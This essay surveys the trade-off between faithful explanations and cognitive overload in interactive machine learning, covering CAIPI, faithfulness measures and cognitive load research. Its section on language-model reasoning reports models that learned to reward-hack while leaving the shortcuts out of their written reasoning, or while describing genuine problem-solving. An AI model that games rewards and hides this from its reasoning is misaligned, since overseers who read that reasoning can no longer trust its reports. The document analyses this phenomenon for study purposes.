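# The trade-off between faithful explanation and cognitive overload in interactive machine learning

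## Teaching a model through its explanations, and why they are said to be partly unfaithful

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model by giving feedback, seeing the updated model soon after, and giving more feedback. A model here is a program that turns an input, such as an email or a photograph, into a prediction, using a rule that an algorithm has derived from examples. Some interactive systems also explain their predictions, for instance by showing the words that counted most towards filing an email under "work", and the person can correct the explanation as well as the label. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes how the model reached its output. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations in this setting cannot be wholly faithful, because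 a full account would overwhelm the user and faithful accounts are slow to compute.

### Training by specialists and training by users

In ordinary applied machine learning, specialists collect data, choose the features (the input properties the model uses), pick an algorithm, tune its settings, assess the result and repeat. People who know the subject supply data and answer questions. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe a project in which machine learning practitioners clustered protein structures for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters by hand and brought a new clustering to the next meeting. The practitioners found this so laborious that they later wrote algorithms that let a person inspect many alternative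 clusterings in one sitting.

Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive training by model updates that are rapid (the model changes immediately in response to the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (the change is small). Speed alone would not help much, because if a correction altered the model in many places at once, the user could not tell which change came from which correction. A biochemist looking at a new clustering weeks later is in roughly that position. When changes are small and quick, people who know nothing about machine learning can steer a model by trial and error.

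The term "interactive machine learning" entered human-computer interaction research in 2003 with Crayons, a system by Fails and Olsen that separated objects from their background in images. The user brushed over a few pixels to mark them as foreground or background, and the system then divided the whole image into the two. Users next brushed over areas where the result was wrong, such as the edges of a hand. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, a talk on this line of work, Olsen said that annotating data, training a classifier and getting feedback took four to five seconds on many problems. Computing an explanation adds to that time.

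### What the user needs to know about the model

How useful a user's feedback is depends on how well they can predict its effect. They make that prediction from a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants email from her colleague Bob to go to a "sports" folder if it mentions hockey and to a "project" folder if it concerns their work. If she can only label messages, she files one of Bob's hockey emails under sports and hopes the system learns from the topic and not the sender. But she can add "hockey" herself if the system shows her which words it uses.

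Kulesza and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and lists the words behind its predictions. Users can add words, remove them or change their weight. In a study with 77 participants, those who had the explanations and the word controls scored 52% higher on a test of their mental models than those who could only label messages. Each of their actions also improved the classifier about twice as much. But the label-only group labelled almost four times as many messages, and when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in those messages, the label-only group's performed better. Because the same participants received both the explanations and the word controls, the study cannot separate the benefit of seeing the model's reasons from the benefit of being able to change them. The mental-model scores are more direct evidence than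 the classifier results that explanations inform users.

Teso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mental model that a user can have of a system. A structural model is a deep understanding of how the system operates, while a functional model covers how to use it and what to expect from it. They think a functional model is often enough for users to interact with the system.

### One round of explanatory interactive learning

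EluciDebug works with a simple classifier whose parts a user can inspect. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, extended the exchange to models that are opaque to the user, including neural networks. Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which the program has a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and asks a person to label those that should improve the model most. In standard active learning, the person learns nothing about the model and can find the process tiring. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which people teaching a robot by example found its constant questions annoying, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

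A round of CAIPI goes as follows.

1. The program selects an unlabelled example that promises to be informative, often one on which the model is uncertain.
2. The current model predicts a label for it.
3. An explainer identifies the components of the input, such as words or patches of an image, that drove the prediction. Teso and Kersting use LIME, which fits a small, simple model around the single prediction.
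4. The user sees the example, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects what is wrong.
5. The program converts a correction of the explanation into new training examples.
6. It adds these and the labelled example to the training data, fits the model again and returns to the first step, until the budget of rounds runs out or the model is good enough.

In step 4, the user's task depends on whether the prediction and the explanation are correct. If both are correct, the model is right for the right reasons and the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label, and CAIPI does not require them to correct the explanation. The new case is a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose that most wolves in the training photographs stand on snow, and that the model correctly labels a picture "wolf" because of the snow. Confirming the label would only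 reinforce this error, so CAIPI asks the user to mark the components that the explanation presents as relevant but the user believes are irrelevant, in this case the snow.

In step 5, the program makes a fixed number *c* of copies of the example for each component marked as irrelevant. Each copy keeps the label but has random or alternative content in place of that component. Marking *m* components yields *c* × *m* new examples, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. In the wolf case, these show wolves, still labelled "wolf", with something other than snow around them.

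The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the classifier separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Every training example must then lie on or beyond the margin on its own side, and examples exactly on the margin on the same side receive the same score. If two counterexamples x₁ and x₂ both lie there, then w · x₁ = w · x₂, where w is the list of weights, so w · (x₁ − x₂) = 0. The two copies differ only in the component that the user marked, so if that component is a single feature, its weight must be zero. In practice the constraint is approximate, because it applies only to counterexamples on the margin.

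Teso and Kersting tested the conversion on 70,000 small images of clothing. They added a patch of pixels to each image, with a shade that matched the label in the training set but was random in the test set. A neural network trained without corrections reached 98% accuracy on the training images and 48% on the test images. Test accuracy rose to 82% with one counterexample per training image and to 86% with five. The corrections were simulated, free of error and covered every training image, so the figures show the value of perfect feedback on a whole dataset, not what a user's first few corrections would achieve. In another of their experiments, counterexamples had little effect on a classifier poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

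CAIPI is still used, but with less uniform results. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, applied it to 1,830 photographs of single people. They used each person's outline in place of a user's correction and altered the background in the copies. In five of six settings, the regions that the explanations highlighted overlapped more with the person than before. Accuracy rose in only one setting, from 74.6% to 75.4%, and fell to 66.1% in the setting with the greatest overlap. The overlap figures are evidence about the model only if the highlighted regions are the ones it uses.

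*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) studied real users. It describes a batched version of the loop, in which the user reviews a series of explanations in a debugging session and the model is then updated. Across two experiments, 713 people looked at blurred photographs in which a box marked where a classifier had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds per image to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so no model improved, but the corrections were generally satisfactory. People can evidently correct explanations quickly when each explanation is a single rectangle.

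### The argument that some unfaithfulness is inevitable

This loop depends on step 3. If the explainer highlights snow when the model responds to the shape of the ears, the user will correct a fault that does not exist, and the counterexamples will teach the model to ignore something it was already ignoring. Teso and colleagues call requests for such corrections deceptive to the user, uninformative for the machine and wasteful. Unfaithful explanations can also mislead people about how far to trust a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical predictions. When the students saw no explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when explanations converged on that rule and 12% when they did not. The explanations therefore changed what the students believed, and the students would have had no way to notice an inaccurate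 one.

Teso and colleagues nonetheless write that "some degree of unfaithfulness is inevitable, for both computational and cognitive reasons". They had already noted a tension among the principles for explanatory systems they adopt from Kulesza and his co-authors, which call for explanations to be sound (true in what they state) and complete (covering everything the model does) without being overwhelming. Their brief case for inevitability contains two separate arguments.

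The cognitive argument:

1. The model's inference is more complex than a user can take in during interaction.
2. An explanation that does not overwhelm the user must therefore be simplified.
3. A simplified explanation is to some degree unfaithful.

The computational argument:

1. Faithful explanations are costly to compute.
2. In interaction, the cost appears as repeated delay.
3. Repeated delay drives users away.
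4. Systems therefore use cheaper, less faithful methods.

Teso and colleagues give one citation for each of the two arguments in the passage. For the cognitive argument, they cite Kulesza and colleagues for the requirement that interaction should not overwhelm the user, which connects the argument's first step to its second. In the cited paper, this requirement is a design principle, headed "But Don't Overwhelm", rather than a measurement of how much explanation is too much. Teso and colleagues give no citation in the passage for the claim that the model's inference exceeds what a user can take in, and they describe the inference only as "potentially" complex. Elsewhere in the survey, they partly support this claim by citing work by Narayanan and others for the point that decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, become hard to interpret when they are large. They assert that avoiding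 overload entails simplifying, and they assume that simplifying makes an explanation unfaithful, although this depends on whether leaving something out counts as unfaithful or only as incomplete.

Designers of later systems have made similar assumptions. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a tool that lets users rewrite the decision rules representing a neural network, and the network changes to match. In their study of 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. After trial sessions with 14 participants, Chen and colleagues made limiting the explanation's complexity one of the tool's design guidelines.

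In the computational argument, Teso and colleagues support the claim about cost by citing *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020), a mathematical paper on one way of scoring each feature's influence on a prediction. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the exact scores are intractable to compute for some common models and tractable for others. The paper does not cover users or waiting times, and Teso and colleagues cite nothing for their claims that the cost leads to repeated delay and that repeated delay estranges users. They also give no citation here for the claim that lighter methods tend to rely on approximations, but earlier in the survey they cite two studies for the imprecision of methods that use random sampling, including LIME. There they also report that a family of methods that typically come with guarantees of faithfulness had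 not yet been used in explanatory interaction. This fits the last step of the argument, although they do not say that cost was the reason.

The computational and cognitive arguments are independent, and they differ in strength. Teso and colleagues write that faithful explanations are "often" slow to compute and that faster ones "tend" to approximate, which makes unfaithfulness common but not inevitable. A faster exact method would remove the problem, as would users who do not mind waiting. Neither would affect the cognitive argument, which concerns how much a person can absorb, however quickly the explanation arrives. Solving that problem would require a model simple enough to explain in full, or a way to shorten an explanation without making it false.

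## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on models that process language, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, which is whether the model's prediction matches the true label. A faithful explanation may therefore be unconvincing, or may explain a wrong prediction.

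In the wolf example, the label "wolf" is accurate, and an explanation that highlights the snow is faithful but implausible, because snow does not make an animal a wolf. Explanatory interactive learning depends on explanations like this, because the implausible reason prompts the user to correct the model. If the explainer highlighted the ears instead, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and the user would approve a faulty model. Designers can build such explainers unintentionally. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program trained on justifications written by people to write a justification for each prediction. Its text resembles a person's reasons, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the model did.

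People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring how well people perform with explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

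### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) divides faithfulness into soundness and completeness. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. Both terms come from formal logic, but in explanations they are matters of degree, whereas a deductive system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement.

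A designer can reduce soundness without reducing completeness, or the reverse. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a system that adds up feature weights but presents its explanation as a set of rules, which reduces soundness. A music recommender that bases its choices on a group of similar listeners, but shows the user only some of those listeners, reduces completeness.

### Three explanations of one email

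Suppose an email filter gives each message a spam score from 0 to 100. The filter takes three features as input: whether the message contains the word "invoice", whether its sender is unknown, and whether it contains a link. The word "invoice" has no effect on the score. The other two features determine the score as follows.

| | Known sender | Unknown sender |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 10 | 20 |
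| Link | 20 | 90 |

An email from an unknown sender contains a link and the word "invoice", and it scores 90. The full rule, which is the table plus the fact that "invoice" has no effect, is a sound and complete explanation of that score.

A shorter explanation, "the link matters", is sound because the score would be 20 without the link, but it is incomplete because it omits the sender and how the link's effect depends on the sender.

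Another short explanation is "the sender and the link add 40 each". The arithmetic works for this email (10 + 40 + 40 = 90). The explanation mentions both features that the filter uses, so it is more complete than "the link matters". But a reader who takes it as an additive rule will expect the score to fall to 50 without the link, when it actually falls to 20.

The figure of 40 is the average of the 10 that a link adds to an email from a known sender and the 70 it adds to one from an unknown sender. The explanation is true as a statement about that average, so its soundness depends on how the reader understands it. A list of features with a number beside each encourages the reader to add the numbers up.

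Changing the numbers would not solve the problem, because any additive rule that gives 10 with neither feature and 20 with either one alone must give 30 with both. Jacovi and Goldberg find that explanations which mark each part of an input by its importance rest on the assumption that the parts contribute independently, which is not true in this filter.

### Whether simplifying makes an explanation unfaithful

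The last step of the cognitive argument is that a simplified explanation is to some degree unfaithful. This holds in general only if "unfaithful" means incomplete, and then it adds little, because any explanation shorter than the full rule omits something. A simplified explanation can still be true, as "The link matters" is, because leaving something out reduces completeness but need not reduce soundness. The difference between incomplete and false matters because the harm that Teso and colleagues fear, users correcting faults that the model does not have, occurs only if users believe something false about the model.

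An explanation can leave out information without being false, although an argument by Jacovi and Goldberg seems to support the stronger reading. They write that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition. They then apply the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more items than boxes, some boxes must hold more than one item, and conclude that explanation and reasoning will differ on some inputs. When there are fewer short explanations than ways of reasoning, several ways of reasoning must share an explanation, but that explanation can be true of all of them. For example, "The link matters" is true of this filter and also of one in which a link adds 80 whoever the sender is, even though it does not distinguish between them. A shared explanation must be false of some ways of reasoning only if it is supposed to settle what the model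 does with every input.

Their own conclusion is more moderate. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, which may vary between models, tasks and kinds of input. An explanation method could then be faithful enough to use on only some emails.

Omissions mislead readers who draw conclusions from what is missing. Someone who takes "the link matters" to mean that only the link matters will expect a colleague's email with a link to score 90, when it scores 20. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes a more serious case, involving models that classify an input by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. Showing the user every example that voted is fully faithful but may overload them if the list is long, while showing only some is simpler but can contradict the prediction. Suppose three of the five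 emails that vote are spam and two are legitimate, so the model predicts spam. If the explanation shows only the two legitimate emails because they are the closest matches, it suggests the opposite result, even though both emails were part of the decision.

Su and colleagues measure the faithfulness of these explanations by their completeness, so by their definition any omission is unfaithful. They recommend showing examples that are representative of the full set, to avoid misleading users. A label such as "two of the five votes" would also help, because users would then know the list is partial. The cognitive argument therefore establishes less than it first appears to, because simplifying always makes an explanation less complete but gives users false beliefs only when they take a part for the whole or, as with "40 each", an average for a rule.

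### Numerical tests of faithfulness

Since people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, researchers usually change the input and observe how the model responds. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) define two measures of this kind in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for models that mark the text supporting their predictions. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its predicted class for an input x, r the words the explanation identifies as important, and x∖r the input without those words.

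comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is the confidence a model loses when the words an explanation marks as important are removed, so a high value is better. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when only those words remain, so a low value is better, despite the name.

Some explanations score every word instead of selecting a set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. On film reviews, LIME, the method used in CAIPI, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random word scores gave 0.058 and 0.330, so both measures distinguished LIME from chance. Both are still in use, for example in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies them to language models with some components removed.

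The email filter shows what these measures detect. Its scores take the place of the model's confidence here.

| Features named in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoice" | 90 − 90 = 0 | 90 − 10 = 80 |
| Link | 90 − 20 = 70 | 90 − 20 = 70 |
| Sender and link | 90 − 10 = 80 | 90 − 90 = 0 |

An explanation that gives "invoice" as the cause rightly does badly on both measures. "The link matters" gets worse results than the full rule because it omits the sender. But "the sender and the link add 40 each" names the same two features as the full rule, so both get the same results, which are the best possible for this email. The measures depend only on which features an explanation selects, not on how it describes their combined effect. A true but incomplete explanation can therefore do worse than one that would mislead the user about what happens without the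 link.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanations that give each feature a number, points out that researchers have measured faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One test is whether the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. If the reference is an email with neither feature, "40 each" also passes this test, since 40 + 40 = 90 − 10.

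A different kind of test does expose the problem. When an explanation can make predictions, researchers can count how often its predictions match the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this measure, called fidelity, for explanations such as decision trees. The explanation "40 each", read as a rule, predicts scores of 10, 50, 50 and 90 for the four combinations of sender and link, while the filter gives 10, 20, 20 and 90, so the rule is right in two of the four cases. When an explanation cannot make predictions, researchers can give people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output.

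Fidelity still compares only outputs, not the processes that produced them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that it assumes two models reason alike if they make the same predictions, but this assumption can be false. Let s be 1 for an unknown sender and 0 otherwise, and let l be 1 if there is a link and 0 otherwise. A model that computes 10 + 10s + 10l + 60sl gives the same scores as one that looks them up in the table. A user who only wants to know where an email will go can ignore the difference, but one who wants to change a weight cannot, because the table has no weights. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore goes further than tests that remove or restore parts of an image, and examines the hidden computation behind a good score.

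Removing words from a review can also lower a model's confidence even if those words were unimportant, because the remaining text looks unlike the model's training data. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort faithfulness scores. They trained a detector to tell whole reviews from fragments and attached it to an existing classifier. The combined system usually returned the classifier's normal output for whole reviews, but for fragments it returned whatever confidence would produce the best faithfulness scores.

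For one type of explanation, this trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictive performance on whole reviews stayed the same. With the trick, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. The experiment shows that a score can depend almost entirely on how the model handles inputs it would never receive in use. It does not show that ordinary scores are inflated, because Hsia and colleagues deliberately designed the system to inflate its scores.

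With images, the tester must also decide what to put in place of the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared over 15 explanation methods by removing the pixels that each ranked highest and measuring the effect on an image classifier. The methods' ranking depended on whether the pixels were replaced with, for example, zero, an average value or random noise. Picard and colleagues proved that the same happens even with a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so explanations based on weight times value do best. Adding noise changes the output by an amount that depends on the weight but not on the value, so explanations based on the weight alone do best. Picard and colleagues also found that, among the common replacements, those that removed more information produced images less like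 real ones.

Researchers have begun to test measures of faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and counts how often a measure rates the faithful one higher. It creates these pairs for explanations in ordinary language by editing the models.

### What happens when a user corrects an unfaithful explanation

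Unfaithful explanations can do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The explanation could do harm by influencing the judge's decision, but it would leave the model unchanged. In interactive machine learning, the user's response to an explanation also changes the model.

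Sometimes an unfaithful explanation only wastes the user's effort. Suppose an explainer wrongly highlights "invoice" in the email that scored 90. The user receives genuine invoices every week, so they mark the word as irrelevant. CAIPI's counterexamples replace "invoice" with other words, but the filter already gives them all a score of 90, so it learns nothing from them. If the explainer highlights "invoice" again in the next round, the system will seem to have ignored the correction. One of Teso and colleagues' principles is that a system should always honour feedback, because users may otherwise stop interacting with it.

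A correction can also make the model worse. Suppose the filter moves any email with a score of 50 or more to the spam folder, and the user reads "the sender and the link add 40 each" as a rule. They conclude that a newsletter from a known sender will score 50 and go to spam if it contains a link. If the program lets them adjust features directly, as EluciDebug does, they may reduce the influence of links. But the newsletter scored only 20, so no correction was needed. The change mainly lowers the scores of emails with both an unknown sender and a link, which are the only ones the filter was catching, so it weakens the filter's ability to detect spam.

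Sound explanations can mislead in a similar way. Teso and colleagues warn that individually faithful explanations can give an incomplete and overly optimistic picture of a model when they do not cover the full range of its behaviour. Suppose that a link adds 10 to an email's score if the sender is known and 70 if the sender is unknown. A user who reviews only emails from known senders will see correct explanations and conclude that links hardly matter.

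Soundness and completeness apply to the whole series of explanations as well as to each one. The examples that active learning selects, often those the model is uncertain about, are a poor guide to how it normally behaves, and users may never review the mistakes it makes with confidence.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is appealing for interactive use because it is in ordinary language and needs no separate explainer, but it may not report what produced the answer (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). Readers can easily find it plausible, which makes its faithfulness harder to judge.

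Researchers have adapted removal tests to written reasoning. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make such reasoning more faithful, uses two of these tests among its measures. One replaces all the reasoning with dots and counts how often the answer changes. The other cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and checks whether the model already gives the same answer. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on it.

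*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) intervenes inside the model instead. It identifies concepts that are active both in the written reasoning and when the model answers directly. It then removes them from the direct answer's computation and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall is evidence that the shared concepts support the answer. If the probability barely falls, the model may have produced the reasoning to justify an answer it had reached in another way.

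These tests can show that an answer depends on the written reasoning, but they are much worse at revealing what the reasoning leaves out. A model could rely on every sentence it wrote and also on a shortcut it never mentioned. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a Google training run in which such omissions became more common. Google penalised shortcuts, which in this case were ways to earn a reward in training without properly doing the task, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

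Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

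This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Google's released systems. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, so the penalty on the text likely caused the change.

Reasoning that omits a shortcut is incomplete, and it can also be unsound. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a report of experiments with openly available models, found unsound reasoning in models trained with a penalty for moving too far from their original behaviour. These models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described genuinely solving the problem.

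Neither case of unfaithfulness came from shortening the explanation for a reader or computing it with a method that needs less compute. Training that acts on the explanation itself can also make it unfaithful, and the cognitive and computational arguments leave this out. This matters for how an interactive system uses corrections. In CAIPI, an objection to the snow changes the classifier's training data. A system that instead trained the explanation to match the user's correction could learn to leave out the snow while the classifier kept using it. Google gives the training run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

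## What cognitive overload is and which explanations cause it

The cognitive argument begins with the claim that a model's inference is too complex for a user to take in during interaction. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. Cognitive overload occurs when an explanation demands more effort than a person can or will give, so that their understanding or performance falls. An explanation that takes a long time to read but leaves the reader better informed therefore imposes a high load without overloading them.

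### Working memory and the sources of load

People hold the information they are currently using in working memory, which has a small capacity. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that it holds about seven items, but one item can be a chunk of several smaller ones. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* with the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who knows the agencies CIA, FBI and NSA has three items to remember instead of nine, so how much a person can hold in mind depends on what they already know.

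The educational psychologist John Sweller applied this limit to learning in cognitive load theory, which he introduced in 1988. As summarised in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), load depends on the amount of information and on how many interdependent pieces a person must consider at once. In the email filter described earlier, the effect of a link depends on the sender, so the reader has to think about the two together. If a link always added 40, the reader could learn the effect of each feature separately, and the filter would be easier to understand even though it used the same features.

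Cognitive load theorists distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the subject itself, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. In the filter, the dependence between sender and link creates intrinsic load. If the program described the filter's four possible scores in a paragraph instead of a table, the extra effort of finding the right one would be extraneous load.

A designer can reduce extraneous load without leaving anything out of the explanation, so only intrinsic load forces a choice between covering everything the model does and keeping the explanation manageable. Intrinsic load varies with the reader's knowledge, since an expert can treat several elements as one chunk, while a novice must piece them together. Wang and colleagues also describe the expertise-reversal effect, in which instruction that helps novices becomes redundant or even counterproductive for people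 who know more.

### How researchers measure load

The standard questionnaire for measuring load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers also record response time, assuming that harder explanations take longer to process.

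Other measures test what people can do with an explanation. In a verification task, they check whether an output follows from the input and the explanation. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they change the input so that the model will give a different output.

These measures can disagree. In the experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, people took longer over more complex explanations and liked them less, but their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. The remaining participants could cope with a harder explanation by slowing down, so their longer response times are evidence of load but not of overload.

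Questionnaires can also understate overload, because someone who ignores an explanation may report little effort. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai and colleagues, 2020), a study of people labelling examples for a model, explanations increased reported workload only among people who knew something about AI. But the people whose judgements became worse were those who knew little about the task. The workload ratings alone would not have revealed this problem.

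### The same content in different forms

Narayanan and colleagues studied which kinds of complexity slow people down most. They showed participants a situation, a set of recommended ingredients for an alien's meal, and a list of rules that supposedly explained the recommendation. Participants had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. A parallel version used symptoms and medicines. Since the aliens were fictional, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

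The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments and analysed the results of 452. They varied the explanation's length from 2 to 10 lines, the number of terms in each rule's output, the number of new concepts, and how often the input conditions appeared. The table shows the estimated effect of each change, with satisfaction measured on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Change to the explanation | Response time in seconds: recipes | Response time in seconds: medicine | Satisfaction: recipes | Satisfaction: medicine |
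|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| One more term in the output | +1.3 | +1.7 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| One more appearance of the input conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Concepts left implicit instead of defined | −15.3 | −11.8 | +0.30 | +0.37 |

Length and new concepts clearly affected response time in both versions. After correction for the number of tests, neither the effect of extra output terms on response time nor the effect of implicit concepts on satisfaction was statistically significant.

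Narayanan and colleagues found that people took 12 to 15 seconds longer with explanations that defined concepts explicitly than with ones that left them implicit. The researchers had expected explicit definitions to save time. In one explicit explanation, a separate line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule uses the word "windy". The implicit version omits the definition and puts the phrase "checking the news or coughing" in the rule itself.

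One possible reason is that each definition adds a line, and the reader then has to combine several lines to reach an answer. The explanations in this experiment had three new concepts on average. At the rates in the table, three more lines would add about 10 or 11 seconds, which could account for most of the delay. But Narayanan and colleagues judged the effect to be larger than extra lines alone would cause.

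The explicit and implicit versions express the same rule, so they are equally sound and complete. The extra time therefore reflects extraneous load, which a designer could remove without making the explanation less faithful. Slower reading did not always reduce accuracy. In the medical version, accuracy rose slightly with the number of new concepts, although it fell slightly with length. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder task sometimes makes people think more carefully.

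Whether an explanation uses rules or weights also affects what people can do with it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Some saw a decision tree, some saw a weight for each feature, and others saw a mixture of the two. They made some predictions with the explanation in view and others from memory.

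When participants could see the explanation, those with rules predicted 78.7% of the mushroom classifications correctly, compared with 65.6% for those with weights. For wines, participants working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think rules suited the mushrooms because the features' effects were less linear and the decision tree was slightly smaller than the one for wines.

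Rules were also harder to remember. Without the tree in view, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wines, whereas people given weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation in view. This could matter in interactive machine learning, where users review one explanation after another and may need to remember earlier ones.

Making the explanations more complex had no significant effect. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared trees two levels deep with trees three levels deep, and lists of three weights with lists of six. But these explanations are all fairly small, and the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, who may have included those most likely to struggle.

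In an earlier round of interviews with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people often simplified explanations for themselves. Some roughly estimated the sum of each feature's value times its weight, ignoring small contributions. Others judged by eye which values were high and remembered only whether each feature counted for or against a classification.

A complete explanation therefore doesn't have to overwhelm people, because they can choose how much of it to use. But their shortcuts may be inaccurate. In a computer simulation fitted to participants' answers, rough arithmetic predicted 48.1% of the wine classifications, while judging by eye predicted 73.3%. For mushrooms, rough arithmetic worked better. Users who simplify a faithful explanation badly end up with an unfaithful mental model.

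### When an accurate explanation does harm

Even an accurate explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation's effect as people's accuracy after studying it minus their accuracy after learning from examples alone. If the result is negative, the explanation is harmful.

They tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to capture all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. All participants practised choosing between moves and found out which were correct, but only half received explanations based on the program's rules.

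Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two bounds. One bound concerns learning the rule. They treat a learner as someone who searches through possible sets of rules, and estimate the largest number of possibilities that a group can handle:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here *n* is the largest number of clauses (rules) that everyone in the group can comprehend, *m* is the number of clause templates, *j* is the maximum number of conditions in each clause, and *p* is the number of basic concepts. In this game, *m* = 4, *j* = 2 and *p* = 2. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. An explanation that exceeds the group's bound should be harmful.

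The other bound is on the effort of using the rule. An explanation should bring no benefit if applying it takes at least as much effort as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person must process at each step. A board position counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. In their worked example, finding a legal move comes to 34: 12 for the question (which contains one board), 21 for the answer (which contains two) and 1 for the result.

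The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose initial performance was close to average. The explanations had no significant effect on positions that could be won in one move, where applying the program's rule took at least as much effort as looking for the winning move directly. They improved performance on positions that took two moves to win. The rule for those positions was to create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty.

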